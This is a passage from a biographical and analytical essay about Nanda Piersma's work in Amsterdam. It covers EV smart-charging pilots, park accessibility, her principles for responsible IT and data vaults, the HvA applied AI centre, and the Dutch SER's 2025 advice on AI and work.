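| 3 phases, 25 A (Tesla Model S) | 20% | 34% |
| 3 phases, 32 A (Renault Zoe) | 8% | 33% |

A technical fault probably caused the e-Golf result, as the pilot stations seemed to give such cars only one of their two phases. Over all 43,904 sessions, 5% of drivers got less energy, 4% got more and 91% noticed no difference. Among newer types of electric car, 14% got more and 5% less. *SEEV4-city Flexpower 1*, an earlier Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences project report that Piersma co-wrote, was more optimistic. It concluded that most charging by fully electric cars could move past the evening peak without harming users.

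The figures of 4% and 5% are uncertain. Subtracting one distribution from another shows only the net shift, so gains and losses at the same power cancel out, and more sessions could have been affected. The city also chose the stations itself instead of drawing them at random. Sessions at the pilot stations lasted 9% longer on average, a difference larger than the effects on drivers.

The effect on the evening load was much bigger. Between 17:00 and 20:00 the pilot stations delivered up to 50% less energy per socket. Much of that demand shifted to a new peak just after 20:00, when the limit rose from 6 to 35 amperes. Bons and colleagues thought the new peak might be harmless, since households use less electricity by then, and suggested raising the limit gradually. They had no measurements from the grid, so they could not say how far its total peak had fallen.

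In a larger trial at 432 stations between November 2019 and March 2020, a similar timetable cut the stations' share of that peak by 1.2 kilowatts per station, or roughly 520 kilowatts in all, according to *Flexible Charging of Electric Vehicles*. The trial also raised the limit on charging current when it was sunny, but cars did not take significantly more energy during the day. A higher limit makes no difference to a car that is already full or cannot charge any faster.

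### Parks and taxis

Piersma's study of parks also concerned shared capacity. Planners often judge access to green space by a park's size and its walking distance. In *Accessibility of green areas for local residents*, Laan and Piersma (2021) added the number of people who live nearby. They combined open data on green areas with population figures to estimate how crowded each area is, and then how much green space is available at each place in the city. As a simplified example, a ten-hectare park offers 20 square metres per person if 5,000 people live nearby, but only 2 if 50,000 do.

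They found that people in crowded neighbourhoods have little green space available even when they live close to a park. A map of walking distances would not show this. The measure covers only potential use, since not everyone who lives near a park goes there. In an earlier article, *Urban Vitality: Re-Evaluating the Availability of Urban Parks* (Laan and Piersma, 2020), they were already working on accounting for facilities such as toilets, picnic areas and sports fields, which affect whether people visit.

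No suitable records existed for taxis, so the researchers used cameras. In *Observing Taxi Behaviour at Charging Stations and Taxi Stands Using Image Recognition* (2020), Groen and Piersma studied a charging station and a taxi stand to help the city match charging points to demand. Piersma later described what was probably the same project in I amsterdam's *Amsterdam's Expertise Centre uses co-creation to build applied AI*. An algorithm had to count the people getting in and out of taxis at Amsterdam Central Station. It had learned to recognise people and cars from millions of examples, but at the station cyclists rode through the picture and trams filled it, and the algorithm once counted ten people getting out of a single taxi.

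The algorithm could recognise a person and a taxi. It was harder to work out which people belonged to which taxi while other traffic blocked the view, and good scores on clear pictures are weak evidence of that ability. A count of ten passengers is easy to spot as an error. If the algorithm had counted two passengers instead of one, nobody would have noticed without checking the video, and such errors are likely to be most common when the station is busiest. The story doesn't include an error rate, so it doesn't show how well the system worked overall. Piersma found the failure understandable, but said that researchers had to take this last step into the street if society was to benefit from AI.

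### Opportunities and privacy

In her 2018 lecture, Piersma discussed the "City Brain", a central system that combines data from sensors across a city. The Chinese company Alibaba had presented one that managed traffic. She argued that cities would work better if such computing became a public utility, like water or electricity, and mentioned that it could even detect loneliness or mental problems. She also set conditions, and Business Intelligence Analytics quotes her as saying that privacy was a precondition for trust and that all residents should benefit from the system and have influence over it. Her most concrete proposal was privacy by design, for example a camera that counts people in a room without saving images.

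By January 2020, Piersma had recently become scientific director of the HvA's new applied AI centre, and the Dutch government had announced a billion euros for AI over seven years. Het Parool's interviewer opened with cookies, wifi tracking and cameras everywhere, which collect data about people almost without their noticing. Piersma replied that public debate was often about the dangers of big data for privacy and security, and that she also liked to talk about the opportunities. She mentioned cameras that spot rubbish on the street and a municipal chatbot that quickly answers personal questions. She said that for the people of Amsterdam to adopt AI systems, all of them would have to understand in essence how the systems worked and trust the results.

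This only partly answers the interviewer's worry, since a person can understand how wifi tracking works and still object to it. Her own research shows how hard the matter is, because the demand model would have been far less accurate without personal records of where individual charge cards had been. The city had approved the use of these records, and the HvA kept them private.

The Flexpower pilot did not meet her condition of public understanding either. The city explained the pilot on its website, but Bons and colleagues expected that most drivers at the 39 stations knew little or nothing about it. This helped the experiment, because drivers unaware of the timetable would not avoid the slow hours or seek out the fast ones. Information at the stations came only in the second phase, which began in 2019.

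## Responsible IT: the lectorate and the book, 2020 to 2024

In 2020 Piersma turned from analysing a city's data to the design of the systems that collect it. *Nanda Piersma benoemd tot lector Responsible IT*, published in ICT-magazine on 1 October that year, reported that she had become lector in Responsible IT at the HvA. She kept her secondment to CWI for urban analytics until September 2021, according to a biography from STM, an association of scientific publishers. The subject of responsible IT was not entirely new to her, as CWI's 2017 announcement of the urban analytics post had listed the security of personal details and transparency about data among the questions for her group.

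The Responsible IT group develops digital technology with the Municipality of Amsterdam under a long-term partnership. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Responsible It* lists aims that include technology that protects privacy and autonomy and excludes nobody, in areas such as health, education and mobility. Researchers work with residents, civil servants, teachers and students, and with IT companies, design agencies and civil society organisations. The city gets research on its own problems, and the group can try out ideas with the people they will affect. One risk is that the city, the group's main partner, also runs systems that the group might need to criticise.

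### The argument of the lecture

Piersma gave her inaugural lecture, "System error, please restart", on 6 December 2022 at Pakhuis de Zwijger in Amsterdam. She also presented *Quantum Cats*, an artwork that Jeroen van der Most made with her team, and a Dutch-language book with the same title as the lecture.

Piersma begins by arguing that, as the use of digital systems boomed over forty years, builders needed solutions quickly and put new systems on top of old ones. Nobody had designed the foundations for worldwide use, or for many of the purposes they now serve. "In many places we have simply used duct tape", she said in Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *System error, please restart* (2022), an announcement published a week before the lecture. Her example is the computer server, which still relies on cooling fans that use a lot of energy. She asked whether anyone inventing the server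 today would choose fans.

In the lecture, as quoted by openresearch.amsterdam, Piersma said that too many IT applications exclude people, violate privacy, give power to large technology companies and even undermine democratic processes. Haste explains some of these harms better than others. A team in a hurry may well forget users who can't read small print, or copy a form that asks for too much information. But an app that passes personal data to third parties often does so because somebody pays for the data, and a company can build a dominant position without hurrying. Piersma recognises the commercial motive, saying that the capitalist business model of many IT companies leaves too little room to start afresh. The two causes need different remedies, though, and most of her proposals address haste.

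Piersma argues that existing legal rules and ethical frameworks offer little or no practical guidance on responsible design, according to Amsterdam Data Science's *Inaugural Speech Nanda Piersma*. In one of her examples, online shops ask festival-goers for a name and address because the standard order form has fields for them, although a ticket requires neither. European privacy law has required organisations since 2018 to collect only the personal data they need. But a developer who installs a ready-made checkout page still gets the address fields with it, and it may be nobody's job to decide whether to remove them.

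Piersma therefore wants designers and builders to take on the problem as well, without breaking the law or reducing the economic value of their products. This is a reasonable request for a shop that copied the form without thinking, and deleting two fields might even bring in more customers. It is much harder for a shop that sells the addresses, because its designers can't remove the fields without reducing the product's value to its owner. A regulator would probably achieve more there than a design method.

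### What "responsible" means

By "responsible" Piersma means transparent, inclusive and non-discriminatory. The ticket shop can serve as a test of all three, with some invented details.

The shop is transparent if buyers can find out which data it collects, who else receives them and why it refused an order. Transparency has a limit, because publishing every rule of the fraud filter would help fraudsters. The shop could still tell a buyer that the filter had stopped the order and offer to have an employee check it.

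To be inclusive, the shop has to work for everyone who might want a ticket, including blind people who use a screen reader and people who don't own a smartphone. If it sells tickets only through an app, it isn't inclusive, even if the app treats all its users the same.

Discrimination is harder to detect. Suppose 10,000 honest people order tickets and the fraud filter wrongly blocks 100 of them, or 1%. If 40 of those 100 belong to a minority of 1,000 buyers, the filter blocks 4% of that group and only 0.7% of everyone else. The shop can't see this difference unless it knows who belongs to the minority, and it won't know if it collects as little data as possible. Testing the filter on volunteers who agree to give their details would solve this problem, although a small test could miss a small difference.

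So the parts of the definition can conflict with privacy, which Piersma also wants to protect. The definition also leaves out some of her own complaints. A company that sold every festival ticket in the country could be transparent, inclusive and non-discriminatory but still have far too much power and run servers that waste energy. Her design principles cover more of these complaints.

### Four principles for designers

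Piersma calls the founding principle digital integrity. People who give blood have normally agreed to it, she says, whereas companies constantly use and analyse personal data without the person's knowledge, even when they don't need it. The comparison treats data almost as part of the body and supports asking for permission. But permission alone would not solve the problem with the ticket shop, because most buyers would tick a box to get to the festival. Asking whether the data is needed is the more useful part of the principle. Piersma had raised this question with students years earlier, when she told them to settle the purpose of a project before collecting data.

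Digital comfort, the next principle, differs from ease of use, because an app may be simple to install and still leave its user wondering whether it is safe. Piersma wants designers to take that unease seriously and to let people see who has their data and block access to it. Designers who measure only how fast people finish an order can miss the problem, because uneasy customers may finish just as quickly as the others.

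Under the human dimension, she objects to using AI for problems that people solved long ago by other means. She questions the use of cameras with image recognition to count train passengers, and prefers the method of the Dutch Railways, which monitors crowding by the weight of the carriages. If passengers with their bags weigh 80 kilograms on average, a carriage with a load of 8,000 kilograms holds about 100 people. If the true average is 75 kilograms, it holds about 107. The estimate is accurate enough to show which carriages are full, and the method cannot identify passengers by their faces.

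In her 2018 lecture, she had proposed a camera that saves no images. By 2022 she was asking whether a camera was needed at all. Whether an alternative works depends on the question, since a scale can show how full a train is but could not have counted the passengers in her taxi study.

Her last principle is future-proofing, which means building systems that last and keep working on other computers. She connects it with the economist Kate Raworth's "doughnut", a model of an economy that meets people's needs without overburdening the earth. CWI gave the environmental argument more prominence when it published the HvA's text under the title *IT systems pollute and discriminate, but we can build responsible IT*. Piersma says users play a part too, because they expect everything to work and forget that the cloud is "a centre in the ground that needs to be cooled".

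She contrasts the four principles with an ethics framework that designers use as a checklist. Using a checklist, the ticket shop might check whether buyers have consented to the use of their address, and add a consent button. Using the principle of digital integrity, it would ask whether it needs the address, and delete the field. The difference is largely in timing, because a principle can shape a design that is still open, while a checklist is often applied once the design has become hard to change. But Piersma passes over an advantage of checklists, which is that an outsider can verify the answers. "Comfort" and "the human dimension" leave a company plenty of room to praise itself.

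### The data vault

Her most developed example is a data vault, or data safe, in which people store their own data and give others permission to use particular items. She applies it to an online purchase, where, she says, the web shop currently collects all the customer's data and passes it on. The table follows her description.

| Party | What it learns now | What it would learn with a data vault |
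|---|---|---|
| Shop | The item, and all the customer's data for payment and delivery | The item and a vault number |
| Courier | Customer data passed on by the shop | The address, from the customer |
| Bank | Customer data passed on by the shop | The order to pay, from the customer |

Suppose someone orders a book about getting out of debt. At present, the shop can link the title to a name and home address, and can keep that record for years. With a vault, the shop would know only that the holder of a certain number bought the book. The courier would take a parcel to an address, and the bank would pay a bookshop twenty euros. None of them would know both who the buyer was and which book they bought, and a thief who broke into the shop's database would find titles and numbers but no names.

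How much privacy this gives depends on details that the example doesn't specify. If the customer used the same vault number everywhere, shops could compare records and build a profile under the number instead of the name. A different number for each shop would prevent that. The shop and the courier handle the same parcel, so they could still match the title to the address by sharing their order records. The bank also sees which shop it is paying, and the name of a specialist shop, such as one that sells wigs to cancer patients, reveals most of what the customer wanted to hide.

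The vault's operator would also know more about the customer than any shop does now if it could read the vault's contents or logged every request. If a large technology company offered the most convenient vault, the design could add to the concentration of power that Piersma criticises. A shop could also refuse to sell to anyone who did not open the vault completely, which would leave customers with little real control over their data, so the vault needs rules about what a shop may ask as well as good software.

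### Restart or repair

The book's title calls for a restart, and in the lecture Piersma dismissed many existing attempts to improve matters as "quick fixes, patch-ups, and band-aids" on the holes in the digital ecosystem. But she also says that responsible IT does not mean redoing everything. She points out that people would not be happy if their banking app stopped working because somebody had started from scratch.

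Her answer is to repair IT systems structurally. She quotes Marleen Stikker, the founder and director of the Waag research institute, who called for such repairs and for a toolbox. The data vault shows how this differs from a patch. A consent button leaves all the data with the shop, while a vault changes who holds them, and the shop, the courier and the bank can all stay in business. CWI explains the title as a term from computer history that symbolises her team's task. The metaphor is weaker than her proposal, because restarting a computer reloads the same programs, including any design faults.

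I find this answer convincing on what to build, but less so on how to get it into use. Piersma's theory is that the technology often exists already and that people and society now have to adopt it. Shops gain little by accepting vault numbers while few customers have a vault, and customers gain little from a vault that few shops accept, so both have a reason to wait. Shops that profit from customer data have another reason to wait. Better design by individual builders does not overcome this. A city might do more by requiring vaults for its own services, and the group's partnership with Amsterdam would be a natural place to try.

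The evidence of the book's reception consists mainly of invitations to speak. Piersma repeated the lecture for 200 people at a municipal staff day on 20 April 2023, according to Hogeschool van Amsterdam's *Gemeente Amsterdam gastlezing System Error Please Restart*. On 8 May she spoke about the responsible use of AI during a working visit by the state secretary Alexandra van Huffelen, an event listed in Hogeschool van Amsterdam's *werkbezoek staatssecretaris Alexandra van Huffelen*. In 2024 she took part in the PublicSpaces conference "Taking Back the Internet!". These invitations show that people who run public systems were interested in her message, but not whether any of those systems changed.

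### From principles to practice

Piersma was already working on design methods when she became lector. In *Responsible Design of Technical Applications of AI*, a four-page paper for the NordiCHI conference in October 2020, Wiggers, Pauwels and Piersma (2020) looked at AI that users never see. They argued that such technical services still model people's behaviour indirectly, which can cause unexpected problems of privacy, fairness and autonomy. They concluded that designers needed methods that account for the possible impact of an AI system.

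Piersma's forecasts of charging demand show why this matters, although the example is mine and not the paper's. A city that followed them mechanically would neglect neighbourhoods where few people charge yet, even though the forecasts look purely technical. The residents would never see the model or have a screen on which to complain about it. Digital comfort is little help here, because people can't feel uneasy about a system they don't know exists.

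An approach based on design choices is also harder to apply to AI that learns from data. In Amsterdam Data Science's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Practice*, Pascal Wiggers gives the example of a website that recommends flights. The order of the results can affect how many clicks each airline gets, and therefore its profit. A designer can think about a fixed order in advance, but if the system learns the order from earlier clicks, part of its behaviour is no longer a deliberate choice, and the designer has to keep checking what it has learned.

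In 2022 Koning and Piersma published *Handreiking voor verantwoord datagebruik*, a guide to responsible data use listed by Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' Centre of Expertise Applied Artificial Intelligence. Their earlier work together on teaching people to handle data included *How To Work With Data* (2019). A guide is the kind of help Piersma said builders lacked, and this one came out the same year as the book.

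Other members of the group have brought the idea closer to programmers' daily work. Rick van Kersbergen developed a process model that turns the theory of responsible AI into concrete steps, and built it into a plug-in for Visual Studio Code, a program for writing software. The plug-in directly addresses the problem of the ready-made order form, because its advice appears where developers are working. Marcio Fuckner studies how to quantify bias in speech recognition, and Sophie Horsman works on a project about the same problem. The non-discrimination part of Piersma's definition needs a way to measure failure, and their research provides one. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Team and contact* describes all three projects but gives no results, so it is unclear how many developers use the plug-in or whether it changes what they build.

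### Succession

Wiggers succeeded Piersma as lector in Responsible IT on 1 April 2024. Her staff page still gave her the title after that date, but the group's page confirms the change. Wiggers had led the group's research on responsible AI as associate lector and, in 2023, had written with Piersma about intelligent technology in education. Under him the group has kept its partnership with the municipality. The HvA now describes the group's task with a slightly different list of values: autonomy, inclusivity, diversity and human dignity.

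In his own inaugural lecture, on 30 October 2025, Wiggers put more weight on the limits of the technology. According to the invitation from the Hogeschool van Amsterdam (2025), he argued that AI is never neutral and is fundamentally unreliable, because it makes mistakes, contains prejudices and has effects that people can only partly predict. He took this as the starting point for responsible development and called for care and attention to counter the speed of the technology.

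## Applied AI and advice to the government, 2020 to 2026

While she led the Responsible IT group, Piersma was also building a centre to get AI into everyday use in professions such as law, nursing and accountancy. That work helped her get a seat on the SER, where she took part in its advice to the government on AI and work.

### The Centre of Expertise Applied AI

Computer Weekly's *Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences combines AI and practice* reports that Piersma, Pascal Wiggers and Martijn de Waal drew up a plan to bring together the AI work that HvA lecturers and researchers were already doing in their own fields. In a brochure about the centre, Chantal Tromp names the rector, Geleyn Meijer, as its initiator. Both accounts can be true if Meijer wanted a centre and the three researchers designed it.

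Sources disagree on when the centre was established. Tromp writes that Piersma was scientific director from 1 January 2020 and that the centre existed from 1 February 2021, while a page from the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences (HvA) gives the earlier date for the centre's establishment. The HvA probably appointed a director first and opened the centre a year later. Piersma still held the post in June 2026 and, according to the HvA's *Team Applied AI*, is responsible for the functioning of the centre and the quality of the research in its labs.

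The HvA's seven labs are spread over its faculties and cover law, finance, marketing and retail, education, health, the management of physical assets, and responsible AI in the public and creative sectors. Piersma told Computer Weekly that academic AI aims at new algorithms, while applied AI aims at successful use, which is "not about the most beautiful or best algorithm". In Tromp's brochure, she says that a fraud detector is worthless if nobody can work with it. In each lab, people who can program therefore design the system together with people who know the field.

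The clearest example is the Legal Tech Lab, which twice trained a group of the city's lawyers with the University of Amsterdam. The lawyers chose procedures from their own practice and built prototype decision trees, programs in which the user answers a series of questions to reach a result. Law students developed the prototypes further during internships and final projects. At the time of the brochure, the city was introducing three of them, for decisions about removed bicycles, towed cars, and permits to split or merge homes. Someone whose car was towed might have to answer where it was parked and whether a sign banned parking there. The program then shows a plain-language explanation of the rule, an indication of whether an objection would succeed, and other ways to solve the problem.

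In education, Bert Bredeweg studies how pupils learn by building models of cause and effect. Jesse Aarden, a lector in physiotherapy on the centre's team, works with care and welfare organisations in the Amsterdam region on exercise programmes to prevent illness. The centre looks for problems that a whole group shares, such as small accountancy firms that struggle to choose among digital tools, and does not work for single companies.

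Piersma expects findings from one lab to be useful in others, but she warns in the brochure that a design can work quite differently in a new setting, sometimes with unwanted results. The decision tree for towed cars would probably adapt well to bicycles, because both follow published rules. Moving a fraud filter from accountancy to welfare benefits would be much riskier, because a false alarm that might take an accountant an hour to resolve could leave a family without its income.

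She regards adoption as an important measure of the centre's success. In one project, architects helped to develop a search system for reference locations and could later add their own filters. She believes that the understanding people gain this way makes them more willing to use AI. She is probably right, but people can also be happy with a tool that treats some of their clients unfairly. The Responsible AI Lab works on this problem of unfairness. Its students have investigated whether Dutch language models share a bias of models trained on the English Wikipedia, which associated men, but not women, with being tough and strong.

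The centre also wanted to grow into a national institute, and applied for a research grant with the universities of applied sciences in Rotterdam and Utrecht and 31 other organisations. The white paper *AI in Actie* (Piersma, Wissink and Fledderus, 2023) describes cooperation on applied IT research among all the Dutch universities of applied sciences.

### The AI impact scan

The HvA has about 55,000 students, and the centre expects AI to affect every profession they train for. It distinguishes three levels of knowledge: every graduate should be able to explain what AI means for their profession, some should also be able to use it in their work, and IT students should be able to build it.

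The centre wants to carry out an AI impact scan for each programme to find out what that programme should teach. The Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences describes the scan as three questions that build on one another. The answers for accountancy below come from what the finance lab's researchers told Tromp about their field.

| Step | Question | Example: an accountant for small businesses |
|---|---|---|
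| 1 | How will AI influence the field? | Software checks all the receipts, where the accountant used to take samples. Clients can get figures more often than once a year. |
| 2 | What will professionals have to be able to do? | Interpret the figures, advise clients about the future, and weigh their privacy against the duty to detect fraud. |
| 3 | What does this mean for the degree programme? | Digital tools get too little attention in the accountancy course and need a place in it. |

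The second step is the hardest. A worksheet from the Hogeschool van Amsterdam for studying changes in an occupation divides much the same question into smaller ones about the knowledge that remains essential, the skills that become more important, professional attitude, ethical dilemmas, and cooperation with colleagues and clients. For example, an accountant who no longer goes through receipts by hand still has to know what a suspicious one looks like to tell when the software has missed it.

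The centre offers such tools only as part of a workshop or training course. This suits the scan, because its results are participants' judgements rather than measurements. Accountants know their work best, but they also have an interest in believing that clients will always need them. Students have good reason to ask how many accountants firms will still employ, but a curriculum workshop is poorly placed to answer that. The government asked the SER a national version of this question.

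### A seat on the SER

The SER has existed since 1950 and consists of employers, employees and independent experts known as crown members. It advises on the main lines of social and economic policy and has duties under the law on works councils, through which employees have a say in their company.

Piersma has been a crown member of the SER since 17 June 2022, according to the SER's *dr. N. (Nanda) Piersma*. The Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences (HvA) announced in *Nanda Piersma new Crown member of the Social Economic Council* (2022) that she was the first crown member from a university of applied sciences and that the SER chose her for her knowledge of digitisation. She said she could advise on the big questions at the SER and help develop concrete proposals in her other networks, including the Netherlands AI Coalition. Ton de Kok, the director of CWI, praised her for connecting practical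 AI research at the HvA with fundamental research at CWI.

Members serve two-year terms. The SER's *Notulen* (2026), the minutes of the council meeting on 18 June 2026, list Piersma as present. She had joined four years and a day earlier, which suggests that her membership was renewed at least twice.

### The advice on AI and work

On 18 January 2024, the cabinet asked the SER how employers, employees and the government could use AI to raise productivity. It also asked how to protect the quality of work and what to do about possible disruption of jobs and incomes.

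The committee that prepared the advice had nine full members, three each from employers, unions and independent experts. The law professor Anna Gerbrandy chaired it, and Piersma and Bas ter Weel were the other two independent members. The advice is therefore a compromise among organisations with different interests rather than Piersma's own programme.

Her part is clearest in the SER's *Notulen* (2024), the minutes of 17 October 2024, when she introduced the unfinished advice to the full council because Gerbrandy could not attend. She said that a good deal of mystification still surrounded AI and gave two examples. One was an automatic chess player whose inventor turned out to be hiding under the table, and the other was Tesla's Optimus robot, which had served drinks at a presentation the week before while employees controlled it remotely. The minutes place the chess player in Turkey in the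 early 1900s, but the story resembles that of the Mechanical Turk, which Wolfgang von Kempelen built in Vienna around 1770. Its figure wore Turkish dress, and the hidden players were hired experts rather than the inventor.

Piersma wanted the council to talk less about technology, which she described as being in "permanent beta", and more about what it could contribute to the economy and society. Her motto was to seize opportunities, bring people along and prevent abuses. She thought the debate had focused on abuses for too long. The official summary of the discussion gives her general message as "AI is not scary". Two years earlier, in her inaugural lecture on responsible IT, she had spoken of systems that exclude people and undermine democracy. The change of tone is striking, but the council was about to write recommendations and needed something different from the audience at a lecture.

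The summary of the finished text, the SER's *AI en werk* (2025), ends with the same three-part motto. The line she presented in October therefore survived the negotiations, though this does not prove that she invented it. The SER's *Agenda* (2025) scheduled the adoption of the advice for 22 May.

The SER's main finding was that the effects of AI on work are hard to predict and depend largely on human choices. An AI system that gives warehouse workers constant instructions and rates every task can increase their stress and reduce their freedom, while one that gives useful feedback can make people more independent. The SER expected some jobs to come under pressure and new ones to appear. It thought AI could help with slow productivity growth and staff shortages, but warned against treating it as a miracle cure.

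One reason is that AI speeds up only some tasks and adds new ones, such as checking its output. Suppose an office worker spends two days of a five-day week writing reports, and AI makes the writing ten times as fast. The writing then takes a fifth of a day. If checking the reports takes half a day, the week's work takes 3.7 days, and the worker can do about 35% more in the same time, which is a large gain but far less than a tenfold one.

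The SER made four main recommendations.

| Recommendation | Examples of what it involves |
|---|---|
| Invest in AI innovation and adoption | Raise research spending to 3% of GDP, and give small firms practical help with their first steps |
| Put decent work at the centre | Involve employees early, and consider their autonomy, stress and fair treatment before introducing a system |
| Keep learning together | Train people in and out of work, and monitor the effects of AI more often |
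| Anticipate effects on distribution | Study whether social security could cope with sudden job losses, and whether taxes and benefits could cope with a shift of income from labour to capital |

The committee mentioned Sam Altman's prediction of "phenomenal wealth" and the 2023 open letter in which Yoshua Bengio and more than 33,000 others called for a pause in AI development because of profound risks to society. It observed that neither the utopian nor the dystopian predictions had come true, and declined to make any such predictions itself. This caution is sensible for an employer deciding whether to buy a planning system. It is less helpful to a government that has to prepare for unlikely but severe events, though the fourth recommendation partly makes up for this by asking for scenario studies.

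The SER also largely left the environment out of its advice, calling it very important but out of scope. The recommendations therefore did not cover Piersma's complaints about servers and their cooling, which are prominent in her work on responsible IT.

### The government's reaction

The advice reached parliament quickly. On 27 May, Sneller (2025, *Mondelinge vragen van het lid Sneller (D66)*) asked the minister of economic affairs, Dirk Beljaarts, about a newspaper report that the SER thought the Netherlands was not ready for AI at work. Beljaarts replied that he was pleased with the advice and saw it as support for the government's policy. He understood the SER to want more money and more focus, but no drastic change of course (Tweede Kamer, *Vragenuur*, 2025). He added that 80 million euros was going to the part of the work that his colleague at the education ministry was responsible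 for.

This reading fits the first recommendation best, since ministers already supported investment in AI. It fits the fourth less well, because if the studies showed that social security could not absorb a wave of redundancies, the government would need to do more than intensify what it was already doing. But Beljaarts was answering questions five days after the scheduled adoption, and the cabinet had planned to respond formally later.

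### Three views of AI at work

Piersma had given her own views two months earlier in the SER's magazine, in an article that also featured the entrepreneur Wouter van Haaften and Justin Hoegen Dijkhof, who was setting up AI supervision at the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. She described AI as a clever way to consult historical data and get advice on what to do next. She said it was "data, electricity and computing power", not magic, so people had to think carefully about what they used it for. In her view, using scarce computing power mainly to make TikTok videos would waste energy.

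Piersma believes AI has to improve the quality of work as well as productivity. If it takes over care workers' paperwork, they should have more time for care. Supermarkets may lose their cashiers but still need people to check purchases or welcome customers. Whether this makes work better depends on who decides how the saved time is used. A hospital could use it for longer conversations with patients, or give each nurse more patients. The SER's advice also addresses this question and calls for employees to take part in the decision, which is a stronger safeguard than hoping the time will go to care.

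Van Haaften was the most enthusiastic of the three. His firm had advised more than 150 companies on generative AI, and he believed that AI tools made organisations ten times as efficient. He sells help with introducing those tools, so the figure needs more evidence than his word. The example of the office worker above shows how hard it would be to reach. His examples of social benefits are more persuasive. People with the muscle disease ALS can clone their voice before they lose it, and blind people can use an app that describes their surroundings.

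Hoegen Dijkhof concentrated on discrimination. If the police used to arrest members of one ethnic group more often, a system that learns from those records is likely to mark members of that group as future criminals. He said that one prejudiced official can do a lot of harm, but a system repeats the prejudice on a much larger scale. He advised organisations to ask first which problem a system is supposed to solve, and then to actively check whether it works for everyone. Piersma agreed.

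All three accepted the need for regulation but feared different mistakes. Piersma did not want Europe to follow the United States, where, in her view, large technology companies can gather data without restraint. She supported the European AI Act as a way to protect fundamental rights, and wanted to prevent AI from increasing inequality. Van Haaften thought the worst thing Europe could do was restrict innovation, because companies would leave for countries where Europe had no control over them. Their positions are closer than they look, since a company that leaves can still fall under European rules when it sells its product in Europe. Their disagreement is harder to resolve for products that never reach the market because the rules make them too expensive to develop, and neither offered evidence on how common that is.

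### Historical data and a new proof

Van Haaften also made a distinction that is missing from Piersma's description of AI. Navigation software and fraud detection use existing data to make predictions, he said, but generative AI can create something new. Her description fits Hoegen Dijkhof's police example very well, because the danger there is that the system repeats the past, though it fits some other systems badly. Even the Legal Tech Lab's decision trees, as Tromp describes them, seem to depend on rules that lawyers worked out and very little on historical data.

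A much harder case came twenty months after the interview, on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

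Claude could not have looked up this proof in historical data, because nobody had found one in 167 years. In Piersma's defence, Claude had learned from mathematics that people had already written down, but so had Alpöge, and nobody would call his work a clever way to consult old papers. A description broad enough to include the proof also includes human mathematicians, and so no longer supports her statement in the same article that AI is "not a higher intelligence". The phrase about data, electricity and computing power is more accurate, because the proof did need all three, but it doesn't describe how much they can achieve together.

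Immediately after that statement, Piersma said that people remain responsible for decisions. This claim does not depend on the earlier one. Hospital directors are responsible for their surgeons' work, although most directors could not perform an operation. They would be responsible for a diagnostic program in the same way, because they chose to use it and can stop using it.

How well people can carry out that responsibility does depend on her description. If a program only summarises earlier cases, an experienced nurse can compare its advice with the patients she remembers. If it reasons further than she can follow, she may have to accept or reject the advice as a whole. Mathematicians can avoid this problem by using Lean to check the steps of a proof, so people mainly have to make sure that the statement it checked is the Riemann hypothesis. A nurse has no such program to prove that a care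 plan is right.

The SER's advice is more specific on this point than Piersma was in the interview. The SER wants the people who oversee an AI system to have the knowledge, time, authority and protection to do so properly, and wants anyone affected by the system's results to be able to complain. It also raises a case that these conditions don't settle, in which an employer buys a system and takes responsibility for it, and the supplier then changes how it works through an update. The SER asked whether the employer could make agreements with the supplier about this or switch certain functions off, and left the answer to further research.
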